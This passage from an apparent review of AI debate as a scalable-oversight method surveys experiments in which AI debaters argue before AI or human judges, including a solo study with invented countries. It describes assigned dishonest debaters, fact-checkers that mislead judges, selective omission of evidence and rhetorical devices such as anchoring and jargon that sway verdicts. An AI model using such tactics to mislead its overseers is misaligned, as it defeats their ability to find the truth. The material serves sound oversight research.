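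A fairer baseline is double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate arguments for both answers. When each side has only one turn, this looks the same to the judge as a debate, because neither side can reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared the two formats in this form. Judges were equally accurate with both at first, but after training, the debate models helped them more than the consultant models did. Debate between trained models therefore has some benefit beyond showing the judge both sides.

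### Gains without verified quotations

The 2025 COVID-19 study and the 2026 study of unfamiliar technologies did not use verified quotations, and people still did better with debate than with consultancy. But debate raised the COVID-19 judges' accuracy by only about 7 points, compared with about 28 in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The lack of verified quotations may explain some of this difference, but people also had opinions about COVID-19 and none about the stories.

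In the 2026 study, debate helped some AI judges and misled others, so AI judges' gains with hidden texts may not hold in debates without verified quotations.

Elasky and colleagues think debaters help partly by fetching evidence, and an earlier test by Khan and colleagues supports this view. When GPT-4 debated before a GPT-4 judge that had the same information as the debaters, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten question sets.

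## Experiments in which the judge can check nothing

Judges in the experiments with hidden texts could rely on verified quotations, and judges in the experiments on public facts may have remembered something useful. In 2026, a researcher working alone removed both kinds of help and posted the results on an online forum. The experiment had AI debaters argue about fictional countries before AI judges that had read nothing about them.

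If the coin proof applied here, a judge who can check nothing could do no better than pick whichever answer seemed more plausible beforehand. Yet the stronger of the two judges reached the right verdict in 98 percent of debates. More surprisingly, both judges did worse when they could ask a fact-checker a few questions.

### An invented blockade

The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their states, political systems, past events and unresolved problems. Each of the 106 questions about the continents came with a right answer, a plausible wrong answer and a suggested way to argue for the wrong one. Answering well required combining several facts from the description and using some judgment, so that the questions were neither trivia nor logic puzzles.

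One question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the Ossene Compact's economy relative to the Taran Confederacy's. The right answer is that it strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt iron and by Year 6 was producing more iron than it had bronze. Trade moved elsewhere, and the Confederacy lost 60 percent of its toll revenue. The wrong answer is that the Compact lost its tin supply and had to develop an inferior substitute at great cost, while the Confederacy kept control of the mountain passes.

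Both debaters were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an AI model with 70 billion parameters, and both had the description of the world. They debated for three rounds, each making one statement per round. The researcher ran three debates on every question, for a total of 318 debates. One judge was a third copy of the same model, and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

After reading a debate, the judge could ask the fact-checker a fixed number of questions. The fact-checker was another copy of the 70B model and had the description. The judge could only ask whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the fact-checker could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

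| Questions allowed | Dishonest side's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

The judges read the same 318 debates in each of the first four rows, so argument quality cannot explain the differences between those rows. A single question raised the 70B judge's wrong verdicts from 6 to 28. The 8B judge's wrong verdicts rose from 59 to 68 with one question, which might be chance, but rose to 83 with two.

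The last row covers only 39 debates. A judge that was still wrong 5.3 percent of the time would get all 39 right about 12 percent of the time, so the perfect score is weak evidence that 20 questions are better than 5. The 8B judge has no result in this row because it ran out of space for text when it asked many questions.

### How the fact-checker misled the judges

The researcher examined debates that a judge had decided correctly without the fact-checker and wrongly with it. In some of these debates, the judge had asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker had rejected it. For example, a judge asked whether the text stated that the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text says the Directorate paid and does not mention any dispute, so the proper reply was "not addressed". The fact-checker answered "no", which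 undermined the honest side. About 60 percent of the 70B judge's new errors were of this type.

The 8B judge more often queried the fact-checker about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker confirmed the statement, and the judge then judged that debater's answer to be better. This accounted for about 80 percent of its new errors. Both debaters can find true statements to make, so confirming an irrelevant one is almost no evidence for either answer (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

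A more careful judge would not have lost accuracy by asking the fact-checker. Without the fact-checker, the 70B judge was right 312 times and wrong 6 times, so the odds that its verdict was right were 52 to 1. Suppose the fact-checker rejects every false claim and one true claim in ten. If it rejects a claim the verdict depends on, the odds fall to about 5 to 1, and the judge should still keep its verdict.

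In the correctness proofs, the debaters lead the judge to the claim to check, but in this experiment the judge chose the claim itself after the debate, and often chose badly. The researcher sees the fact-checker's mistakes mainly as a design flaw, but points out that people also tend to trust a speaker who has said something true but irrelevant.

### Reasons to doubt the 98 percent

The experiment has no baseline without debate, so the judges' accuracy does not show how much they learned from the debaters. The judges could not have remembered anything about the invented worlds, but they could have guessed the answers.

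The wrong answers may simply have looked worse. Those in Khan and colleagues' experiment had tempted real readers, and an AI judge answering alone did no better than chance. The researcher reports no similar test of the invented questions. In the blockade example, the right answer has 48 words, including a date and a percentage, while the wrong one has 29 words and no figures. But someone who knew only that there had been a blockade might well guess that it did harm, so this question may have favoured the wrong answer.

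The dishonest debaters may also have argued too timidly. The researcher published one round of the blockade debate, in which the dishonest debater accepts the honest side's main facts. It concedes that iron output overtook bronze but calls this misleading, and it describes the loss of toll revenue as temporary. The judge could not check either fact, so the debater could have denied both or made up its own figures. By conceding them, it gave the judge good reason to believe them.

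Developers train most chatbots to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that this may make it harder for a model to argue for a falsehood. They propose repeating such experiments with models trained only to be helpful. Relatedly, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models debating subjective questions persuade judges better when they argue for the side they already believe. These questions have no agreed answer, so the finding doesn't show whether judges reach the truth.

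Some experimenters forbid debaters to invent facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two AI systems accuse different suspects in a detective story with a known solution. They may interpret the story's facts differently but may not add any. This is a reasonable way to study how judges weigh evidence, but if the disputed fact were unobservable, nobody could tell whether a debater had broken the rule.

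A bolder liar might still have lost, because the honest debater could draw on a page of consistent details, while a liar would have had to invent its own. If this difference gave the dishonest side away, the experiment supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The 8B judge made about ten times as many mistakes on the same transcripts, so noticing any such clues took some skill. The researcher also suggests that the 8B model may have been too small to judge reliably, however good the arguments were.

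Pairing each world with a second version would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include such pairs. In the second version, the blockade would weaken the Compact, but the question and the two possible answers would stay the same. A judge relying on plausibility alone would give the same verdict in both versions, so a judge that changed its verdict with the facts must have learned something from the debaters.

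The effective sample is also smaller than the number of debates. The three debates on each question share the same right and wrong answers, so the 70B judge's six mistakes could come from as few as two questions. The 70B judge was also the same model as the debaters, so that part of the experiment did not test a weaker judge.

These results do not contradict the coin proof, which applies to debaters who argue as well as possible. The researcher told the dishonest debaters to argue convincingly but did not train them to win.

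### Questions with no text to consult

Kenton and colleagues did include a no-debate baseline in their 2024 experiment. Five of their question sets came without an article:

- general exam questions
- difficult science questions
- maths word problems
- logic puzzles
- questions that tempt AI models to repeat common falsehoods

A weaker judge therefore differed from the debaters only in ability. It had nothing to look up, though it could still redo a calculation or recall a fact.

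On these questions, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The comparison with answering alone was much less favourable.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | lower |
| GPT-3.5 | higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | lower |

Gemini 1.5 Pro also played the debaters, so its result as a judge doesn't show whether debate helps a judge weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates. They consider the middle two judges the most informative and conclude that debate gave those judges little or no benefit. Even GPT-3.5's gain is weak evidence, because if debate made no difference, four independent comparisons at a 5 percent threshold would still have almost a one in five chance of producing at least one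 significant result.

Debaters did find it easier to argue for the right answer, particularly on these questions, but that advantage could come from what the judge already knew. With hidden texts, more persuasive debaters had made the judge more accurate, but here they did not clearly do so. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend less on debaters when they can answer from their own knowledge. They also suspect that models are less practised at judging debates than at answering questions, which training might correct.

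*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) used the same questions about common falsehoods and varied the models' general ability. Judges performed better as their ability rose, but debaters performed about the same regardless of theirs. This is encouraging if debaters become very persuasive, but judges may have improved partly because more capable models know more of the answers.

These experiments used models that are now old, but newer judges have also had mixed results. In the study of unfamiliar technologies, Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no source that the judges lacked. They tested eight AI judges without telling them what to believe, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 92.9 to 96.0 percent, which may be chance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o changed by less than two percentage points. All three small open-source models became less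 accurate.

Carro and colleagues think the judges had probably seen most of the relevant facts in training, so debate could add little. They also suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are only moderately stronger than the judge, but they call this tentative because they did not vary the gap in strength directly.

### What a critic adds when the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the judge could see the whole problem and a proposed answer. Their results help explain what a judge loses when it can check nothing.

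In their version of debate, one AI system, the proposer, writes a computer program or solves a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the answer and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. The critic does not have to disagree, and both systems can win or lose. The researchers had tests for the programs and solutions to the puzzles, so they could grade the judges.

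They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by always agreeing with the proposer. The table also shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had tested the answer themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge tested the answer: consultancy → debate |
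|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statement as testimony. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough to make debate help.

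Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a programming problem that shows how testing works. The program had to construct a tree, a branching diagram with one node at its root, given the number of nodes, n, and a required total, s, for the sizes of all the subtrees. The total is smallest when all the other nodes are attached directly to the root. There is then one subtree of size n and n − 1 subtrees of size 1, for a total of 2n − 1.

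The proposer's program rejected a required total only if it was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3. Without having to trust the critic, the judge worked out that three nodes need a total of at least 5, saw that the program would accept 3, and changed its verdict.

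A gpt-oss judge had the same opportunity and missed it. The critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge's table of checks included a special case for 0 that the program did not have, and the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. Following the code line by line would have shown that the program prints 4 for that input.

In the successful pairings, debate helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of this reduction came from the critic's first statement. Judges that read only that statement agreed with judges that read the whole debate on 94 to 99 percent of verdicts.

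Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The critic's advantage and the judge's testing were either both present or both absent, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairings were also the most capable. The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen models fell to about 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

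### When there is nothing to test

The argument about the tree worked because the judge could count subtrees and follow the code. In the barn fire, a critic might say that the hay was damp that night. If no evidence of this remains, the judge cannot test the claim and can only decide whether to believe the critic or the proposer, who denies it. The gpt-oss judge made a mistake by treating a testable claim as testimony, but here the judge has no other option. Even a more capable judge could not meet the condition that it test the critic's claims.

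A judge that can check nothing could still do well by trusting a critic that is usually right. In the successful pairings, judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1, about what they would have scored by copying its verdicts. But a judge needs a reason to believe that the critic is more reliable than itself. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to measure this on a small set of questions from the same subject before using debate. That requires known answers, which nobody has for unobservable facts. Developers could test the critic on fires with known causes, but they would have to assume that it is equally reliable about fires nobody can explain.

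The judge's reason to trust a critic also depends on whether the critic is free to agree. If a critic accepts most right answers and rejects most wrong ones, its disagreement is evidence that an answer is wrong. In a debate with assigned sides, the opponent disagrees whether the answer is right or wrong, so the disagreement itself is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1).

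## Debates on circumstantial evidence

If evidence from the night of the barn fire survives, the judge no longer has to rely on what the debaters say. One debater might produce a photograph showing that the haystack was charred most deeply at its centre, or a farm record of how wet the hay was. Both are circumstantial, but the judge can inspect them.

In a debate about what caused a fire, debaters can say "the hay was damp" whatever the true cause, but any genuine trace they show must come from the fire. Because the true cause produced these traces, they favour the honest side on average. How much this helps the honest side depends on who chooses which traces the judge sees.

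### Why traces favour the true answer on average

Suppose that a certain kind of trace points to the true answer two times out of three and to the false answer one time in three. Its likelihood ratio is 2, so a judge who sees one should double the odds of whichever answer it points to. Two times out of three this doubles the odds of the true answer, and one time in three it halves them. The average gain is

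2/3 × (+1) + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3

of a doubling per trace. Ten such traces give an average of 3⅓ doublings, which turns even odds into odds of about 10 to 1 for the truth.

The same holds for evidence of any kind. If the average covers the traces that the true answer tends to produce, then

average of log [P(trace if true) / P(trace if false)] ≥ 0

This follows from the inverse of the ratio, which averages at most 1. Multiplying each inverse ratio by P(trace if true) leaves only the probabilities under the false answer, which add up to no more than 1. In the example, the average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the logarithm of the inverse ratio averages at most 0. The logarithm of the original ratio therefore averages at least 0, and it averages exactly 0 only if every trace is equally likely under both answers.

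An average gain does not guarantee a gain in every case, since an innocent neighbour may have bought petrol that afternoon. The result also assumes that the judge knows how likely each trace is under each answer. A judge who thinks hay burns from the inside only when somebody lights it there will misread the photograph, and more traces of the same kind will make the mistake worse.

### When each side picks its own traces

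An example with invented numbers shows what happens when the debaters choose. Two answers start out equally likely, and ten traces of the kind just described survive. Each trace independently points to the truth with probability 2/3. A judge who sees all ten and follows the majority is right 79 percent of the time, faces a tie 14 percent of the time and is wrong 8 percent of the time (figures are rounded). Breaking ties with a coin toss raises the judge's accuracy to 86 percent. A lead of six traces to four disappears if the judge misreads one of the six. Li and colleagues rule out this kind of sensitivity by requiring stable decompositions.

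Now suppose that each side may show three traces and shows only those that favour it. The honest side can almost always find three, and the dishonest side can find three misleading ones among the ten traces 70 percent of the time. The judge therefore usually sees three traces for each answer. This tie is equally likely whichever answer is true, so the judge learns nothing from it.

The table shows how the result changes with the quota, assuming the judge sides with whoever shows more traces and tosses a coin to break ties.

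| Traces each side may show | Honest side can fill its quota | Dishonest side can fill its quota | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | 98% | 51% |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 90% | 55% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 70% | 65% |
| 4 | 98% | 44% | 77% |
| 5 | 92% | 21% | 86% |

When each debater selects three traces, the judge sees up to six and is right 65 percent of the time. This is slightly worse than with a single random trace, which would make the judge right 67 percent of the time. Six random traces would raise that to 79 percent.

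With a quota of five, the judge does as well as it would after seeing all ten traces. A longer debate would add nothing, because the side with fewer traces has already run out. How well the judge does depends on whether the debate lasts long enough for the dishonest side to run out of misleading evidence.

More evidence can make a short debate less useful. If 100 such traces survive, a judge who saw them all would almost never be wrong. But about 33 would be misleading, so both sides could nearly always fill a quota of 20, and the judge would again do no better than chance. A quota of 40 would work much better, because the dishonest side could fill it only about one time in ten. Thirty halvings were enough to check the count of primes among a billion numbers, but there is no similar shortcut for weighing many small traces, so the debate has to grow roughly in proportion to the evidence.

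### Strong traces and weak ones

Real traces differ in strength, so a debater with limited space will show the strongest. Kovařík and Carey (2019) study this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* with a model they call feature debate. In this model, the world is a list of features, and a debater reveals one each turn. They assume debaters reveal features truthfully, since an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could then check that feature. Each side makes N statements, and the judge works out a probability from the revealed features.

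When the features are independent pieces of evidence, their strengths add up on a logarithmic scale, such as the count of doublings used above. Each debater has a pile of favourable features and plays the N strongest. The judge ends at

starting log odds + (N strongest for) − (N strongest against)

The error in this result is the difference between what the two debaters still have in their piles.

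Suppose the honest side in the barn case has twelve traces, each of which doubles the odds that the hay ignited by itself. The dishonest side has only a petrol can and a threatening letter, but each multiplies the odds of arson by eight. All the evidence together favours self-ignition by 64 to 1. If each side may show only two traces, the judge weighs a factor of 4 for self-ignition against a factor of 64 for arson, and ends up favouring arson by 16 to 1. The two sides are even if the limit is six traces each, and the honest side leads if it is seven.

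The judge in this model ignores that the debaters chose what to show. A judge who took this into account would be less confident about arson, but would still need some idea of what the honest side had left out. Kovařík and Carey suggest limiting this uncertainty by having the debaters show their strongest evidence first, so that no hidden feature can be stronger than the last one its side revealed. In the ten-trace example, four traces stay hidden when both sides fill their quotas of three. Those four could shift the odds by at most four doublings, a factor of 16, in either direction.

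Some claims need more evidence than their denials. Suppose the honest side wants to prove that nobody entered the yard during any of ten hours, and the judge starts at even odds for each hour. Showing that nobody entered during nine of the hours raises the probability only to 50 percent, and the opponent can keep it there by avoiding the subject. Kovařík and Carey prove that N statements per side are enough for any question that depends on at most N features, because either debater can then show everything relevant. With one more feature, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

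A dishonest debater can also waste the other side's turns. If it shows the petrol can, the honest side may have to use a turn to explain it with a receipt for tractor fuel. Kovařík and Carey describe this kind of stalling, in which explaining one true but misleading fact may require several others.

Selection can also help the honest side when its best traces are stronger than anything the liar can find. The 2018 proposal for debate included an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs that could see the whole image argued for different digits and revealed three pixels each to a judge program. They could not lie about the pixels. The judge named the right digit 59 percent of the time from six random pixels, and favoured the honest side 89 percent of the time after a debate. Some of this gain comes from choosing between two digits instead of ten.

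In that experiment, it was particularly easy for the lying program to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest program could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

### How to read missing evidence

In the earlier example with ten traces and a quota of three, the dishonest side cannot fill its quota 30 percent of the time, compared with only 0.3 percent for the honest side. If only one side fills its quota, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 88 in that side's favour. This is much stronger evidence than any single trace shown to the judge, which only doubles the odds.

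But the judge has to know that ten traces exist. Suppose instead that half of the time only four survive, and the judge cannot tell when this has happened. An honest debater may then present fewer traces than expected because the rest are gone, and the likelihood ratio for the same gap drops from 88 to about 8. A judge should also allow for carelessness, since honest debaters in the hidden-text experiments often failed to use passages that would have helped them.

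*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) analyses the general problem of selective disclosure by a single sender who has a large set of genuine data. The sender can omit observations but not invent them, and wants the receiver to believe in a more favourable state of the world. The sender's best strategy is to drop observations until the rest look like a complete set from that state.

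Suppose a debater on the wrong side has 90 traces, of which 30 support it and 60 do not. It can drop 45 of the unfavourable ones and show 30 for its side and 15 against, which is what an honest debater with 45 traces would typically have. The trick fails if the judge knows that there were 90 traces, because half are missing. Otherwise the deception can work, and an honest debater who had only 45 comes under suspicion. Gao finds that the scope for imitation grows with the receiver's uncertainty about how much data the sender started with.

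Asking an AI system for a balanced selection of evidence is a weak safeguard, because a selection that includes some unfavourable traces can still mislead. Establishing the number of traces before the debate begins, for example by having both sides agree on a list, would help more. The judge could then see how much each side had left out without reading every trace.

Gao's sender has no opponent, but in a debate the other side can present the 45 missing traces if it has them and has room to show them. How well this works depends on what the evidence can prove. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds, much as Milgrom and Roberts did, that competition never leaves the receiver worse off if opposed senders can prove the exact state of the world at no cost. Circumstantial traces are less favourable because neither side has a document that settles the dispute.

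Competition can even do harm if showing evidence is costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies senders who can conceal what they know but cannot lie. Each sender may or may not have evidence, and the decision-maker cannot tell a sender who is hiding evidence from one who has none. If messages are free, each sender discloses exactly as much as it would alone.

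When disclosure is costly, a sender with mildly favourable evidence has to decide whether to show it. If the sender stays silent, the decision-maker thinks less well of its case than the evidence warrants. The sender expects an informed opponent to correct some of this, since the opponent's evidence should on average move the decision-maker towards what the sender already believes. This makes silence less damaging, so the sender is more likely to withhold its evidence. Kartik and colleagues show that adding a second sender can therefore leave the decision-maker worse off, even if the two want opposite outcomes. They think this weakens the case for adversarial procedures in litigation, where preparing evidence is expensive.

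The effect reverses if senders lose something by concealing evidence rather than by disclosing it. Adding a sender then leads each one to disclose more, and the decision-maker always benefits. This suggests that AI debate should make it easy to show traces and should penalise debaters who hide them. Unlike a penalty for lying, this penalty can work even when nobody knows who started the fire, because someone only has to find the hidden photograph. An opponent with access to the same files has a strong incentive to look for it.

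### Detective stories before 369 judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, tested human judges on debates about circumstantial evidence. Each of 369 people read one debate about a short detective story, without seeing the story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. Participants received $4.50, plus 50 cents if they chose the right side.

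Both sides had the same small quota of evidence. An AI model that had the solution chose the facts in advance. In an ordinary debate, each side gave one reason to suspect the person it accused and one reason to think the other suspect innocent.

In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. The culprit, Fiona, wore pointed heels that could have left dents in the bedroom carpet. Her rival in the debate, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets that could have held the necklace. Both had used a restroom from which the necklace was visible.

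In the study's appendix, Liu and colleagues report results for 72 people who judged unaltered debates. Of the 32 judges who heard the debater accusing the culprit first, 75 percent were right, compared with 32 percent of the 40 who heard that debater second. Overall, about 51 percent of the judges were right, which is no better than chance.

In the ten-trace example, one trace from each side also leaves the judge close to chance. The stories may have produced the same result for the same reason, since both sides could always find something to fill a small quota. But the study did not test longer debates. It also had no group that judged without a debate, so it cannot show whether the debates helped.

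The puzzles are hard even with all the evidence. According to *True Detective* (2022), the collection by Maksym Del and Mark Fishel that supplied the stories, people who read a whole story name the culprit 47 percent of the time on average. These readers have more suspects to choose from than the judges, so the figure is not directly comparable with the judges' 51 percent. The website's ten best solvers succeed 80 to 90 percent of the time, which suggests that the full stories usually contain enough evidence to identify the culprit.

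### Rhetoric, speaking order and physical evidence

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether rhetoric could sway the judges when the underlying story stayed the same. They rewrote one side of each debate to use one of four devices:

- anchoring, in which the debater keeps returning to the same early point
- logical fallacies, such as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim
- legal or technical jargon
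- greater length

The other side's text did not change. The side accusing the culprit had the device in half of the altered debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect had it in the other half.

The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 67 percent of verdicts when it used a device and 50 percent when its opponent did, and the shift is half of that difference before rounding. In unaltered debates the first speaker won 71 percent, so the devices seem to have mainly helped the second speaker.

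The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was individually statistically significant. Greater length had the largest estimate, but the longer version also included another reason and the facts supporting it. People may have reasonably responded to the extra evidence rather than the length.

Judges had trouble noticing the devices. They reported biased argument in 55 percent of the altered debates and 49 percent of the unaltered ones. Only 30 percent correctly identified the side using a device. Those judges agreed with that side less often than other judges did (48 percent versus 63 percent), but were no better at finding the culprit. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

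Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Across all debates, judges were right 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. In Kovařík and Carey's model, order makes no difference when the features are independent evidence. They treat a large order effect as a warning sign that the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

However, Liu and colleagues never reversed the order within a story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain the gap. Votes by people who read the full stories offer a rough check on whether the first two were easier. Of the "guilty" votes for either the culprit or the rival, the culprit received 84 and 53 percent in the first two stories and 58 and 86 percent in the others. The first two were therefore not obviously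 easier for readers with all the evidence. The six AI models that judged the same unaltered debates did not favor the first speaker. Together they gave 5 correct verdicts out of 12 when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 8 out of 12 when the accuser spoke second.

Liu and colleagues also analysed written explanations from 242 judges. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Almost all of the difference comes from the story about the necklace, so relying on physical evidence may not help judges in general.

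| Story | Right, citing mainly physical evidence | Right, citing mainly something else |
|---|---|---|
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 29 of 34 | 4 of 16 |
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 12 of 19 | 31 of 41 |

In the other two stories, only three judges relied mainly on physical evidence. In the quarterback story, the judges who relied mainly on it were slightly less accurate than the others.

The likelihood ratio explains why the dents were such a good clue. Marks from pointed heels are much more likely to appear on the bedroom carpet if Fiona went in than if she stayed out. The colonel would have worn the same baggy suit whether or not he stole anything, so his pockets show that he could have hidden the necklace but are hardly evidence that he did. Of the 13 judges of this story who relied mainly on opportunity, only two were right. It might be better to have judges ask how likely each fact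 would be if the other suspect were guilty than to tell them to look for physical evidence.

Four stories are too few to generalise from. In each story, the researchers also chose the innocent suspect who looked most guilty, measured by the balance of "guilty" over "innocent" votes from readers. This makes the debates close and probably lowers accuracy, although the colonel was the only chosen suspect with more "guilty" than "innocent" votes.

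The researchers also tested each altered debate on the six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the device and none changed away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of devices that had already worked on an AI judge. The effect might be smaller with ordinary rhetoric and larger with debaters trained to win.

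## How historical scientists establish events nobody observed

The judges of the detective stories had to choose a culprit using a few facts that someone else had picked. Geologists, palaeontologists and astronomers also study events that nobody saw, and they have reached agreement about some that happened tens of millions of years ago. Comparing these scientists with debate judges helps show which of the judges' difficulties come from studying the past and which come from the debaters.

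### Rival explanations and a smoking gun

Experimenters can repeat a test and change one condition at a time, but scientists who study a single past event, such as an extinction, cannot rerun it. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), the philosopher Carol Cleland argues that these scientists use a different method that is no less rational. They start with puzzling traces and propose several rival explanations, each of which gives the traces a common cause. Then they search for a "smoking gun", a trace or set of traces that one of the rivals explains clearly better than the others do.

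One of her examples is the dispute over whether continents move. In 1912, Alfred Wegener proposed that they drift apart, which explained why the coasts of Africa and South America match and why similar rocks and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Under the competing theory, the Earth's crust moves only up and down as the interior cools and shrinks. Decades later, scientists found the smoking gun on the floor of the Atlantic, where bands of rock with alternating magnetic direction lie symmetrically on either side of a central ridge. New sea floor spreading out from the ridge would produce this pattern, but a crust that only rises and sinks would not. Even so, many scientists waited a few more years for an explanation of what moves the continents.

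A smoking gun favours one explanation only over the rivals people have thought of. In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (2011), Cleland adds that the correct explanation may not be among them, and that later evidence can reopen a question that seemed settled. She suspects that her account, which doesn't use likelihood ratios, could be restated in terms of Bayes' theorem. A smoking gun would then be a trace many times more probable under one explanation than under any of its current rivals.

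### Why a few traces can be enough

This method would rarely work if most events left only one trace or none. Cleland expects most events to leave more, for a reason that comes from *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). In that paper David Lewis, also a philosopher, tried to explain why we think the future depends on the past but not the reverse.

Lewis calls a set of conditions a determinant of a fact if, given the laws of nature, they guarantee the fact and none is superfluous. A fact with several determinants at the same time is overdetermined. Earlier events seldom overdetermine later ones; the stock example of when they do is two bullets piercing a victim's heart at the same moment. Lewis suggests that later events almost always overdetermine earlier ones, and do so to an extreme degree, because whatever happens leaves many varied traces. He calls this difference the asymmetry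 of overdetermination.

Cleland gives the example of a baseball that breaks a window. A few pieces of glass are enough to show that the window broke, and many different handfuls would do. Someone could have prevented the accident just by keeping the ball from hitting the glass, but to hide it afterward they would have to remove every piece separately.

Inferring effects from causes is harder than the reverse. Somebody who finds the burned ruins of a house can be sure that there was a fire. Knowing about a short circuit isn't enough to be sure that a fire followed, because a short circuit burns down a house only if something flammable is nearby and no sprinkler puts the fire out.

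Some facts about an event leave more traces than others. Ash and charred beams make it obvious that the barn burned. But the debaters disagree about how the fire started, and a fire destroys much of the evidence of its cause.

Overdetermination also makes forgery difficult. Someone who plants a false trace usually leaves other traces of the forgery, and a genuine trace may come with signs that nobody had the means to fake it. An honest debater could use those other traces to expose a forged farm record, if somebody can examine the paper.

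But Lewis claims only that the traces exist. He writes that most are so small, scattered or complicated that no human detective could ever read them. That doesn't affect his argument, though it matters a great deal to a judge. Cleland needs the stronger claim that researchers can often find and read enough of the traces, and her evidence for this is mostly their record of success.

A handful of traces also probably never strictly guarantees its cause. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* argues that Lewis's analysis fails in many ordinary cases involving thermodynamically irreversible processes, which never run backwards in practice. Cleland allows for a weaker version in which a few traces make their cause highly probable. This is enough for a judge who weighs likelihood ratios and so does not need certainty.

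### The impact at the end of the Cretaceous

Cleland's main example is the extinction that killed the dinosaurs and an estimated 75 to 85 percent of all species about 65 million years ago. Before 1980, palaeontologists took many explanations seriously, including disease, climate change, a nearby supernova, volcanic eruptions and a meteorite. No evidence strongly favoured any one of them, and most palaeontologists suspected they would never know the answer.

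A thin layer of clay, which geologists call the K–T boundary, marks the end of the Cretaceous period in rocks around the world. Walter Alvarez, a geologist, wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that meteorite dust brings to Earth at a known, steady rate. They expected very little iridium but found about ten parts per billion, compared with a background level of about 0.3. Other researchers found excess iridium elsewhere, including levels 1,000 times the background at some North American sites.

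The Earth's crust contains little iridium because most of the planet's iridium sank as it formed. Asteroids and comets often contain more, but so does the Earth's mantle, and volcanoes bring mantle material to the surface. Eruptions in India's Deccan Traps had covered at least a million square kilometres with lava at about the time the iridium was deposited. The iridium therefore favoured an impact or volcanism over every other explanation, but did not settle which was responsible.

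The iridium evidence didn't strictly refute the other explanations for the dinosaurs' extinction. Cleland points out that an epidemic could have killed them shortly before or after an impact. But then the extinction and the iridium would have coincided by chance, which is improbable. Scientists stopped discussing the disease hypothesis without ever announcing that they had disproved it.

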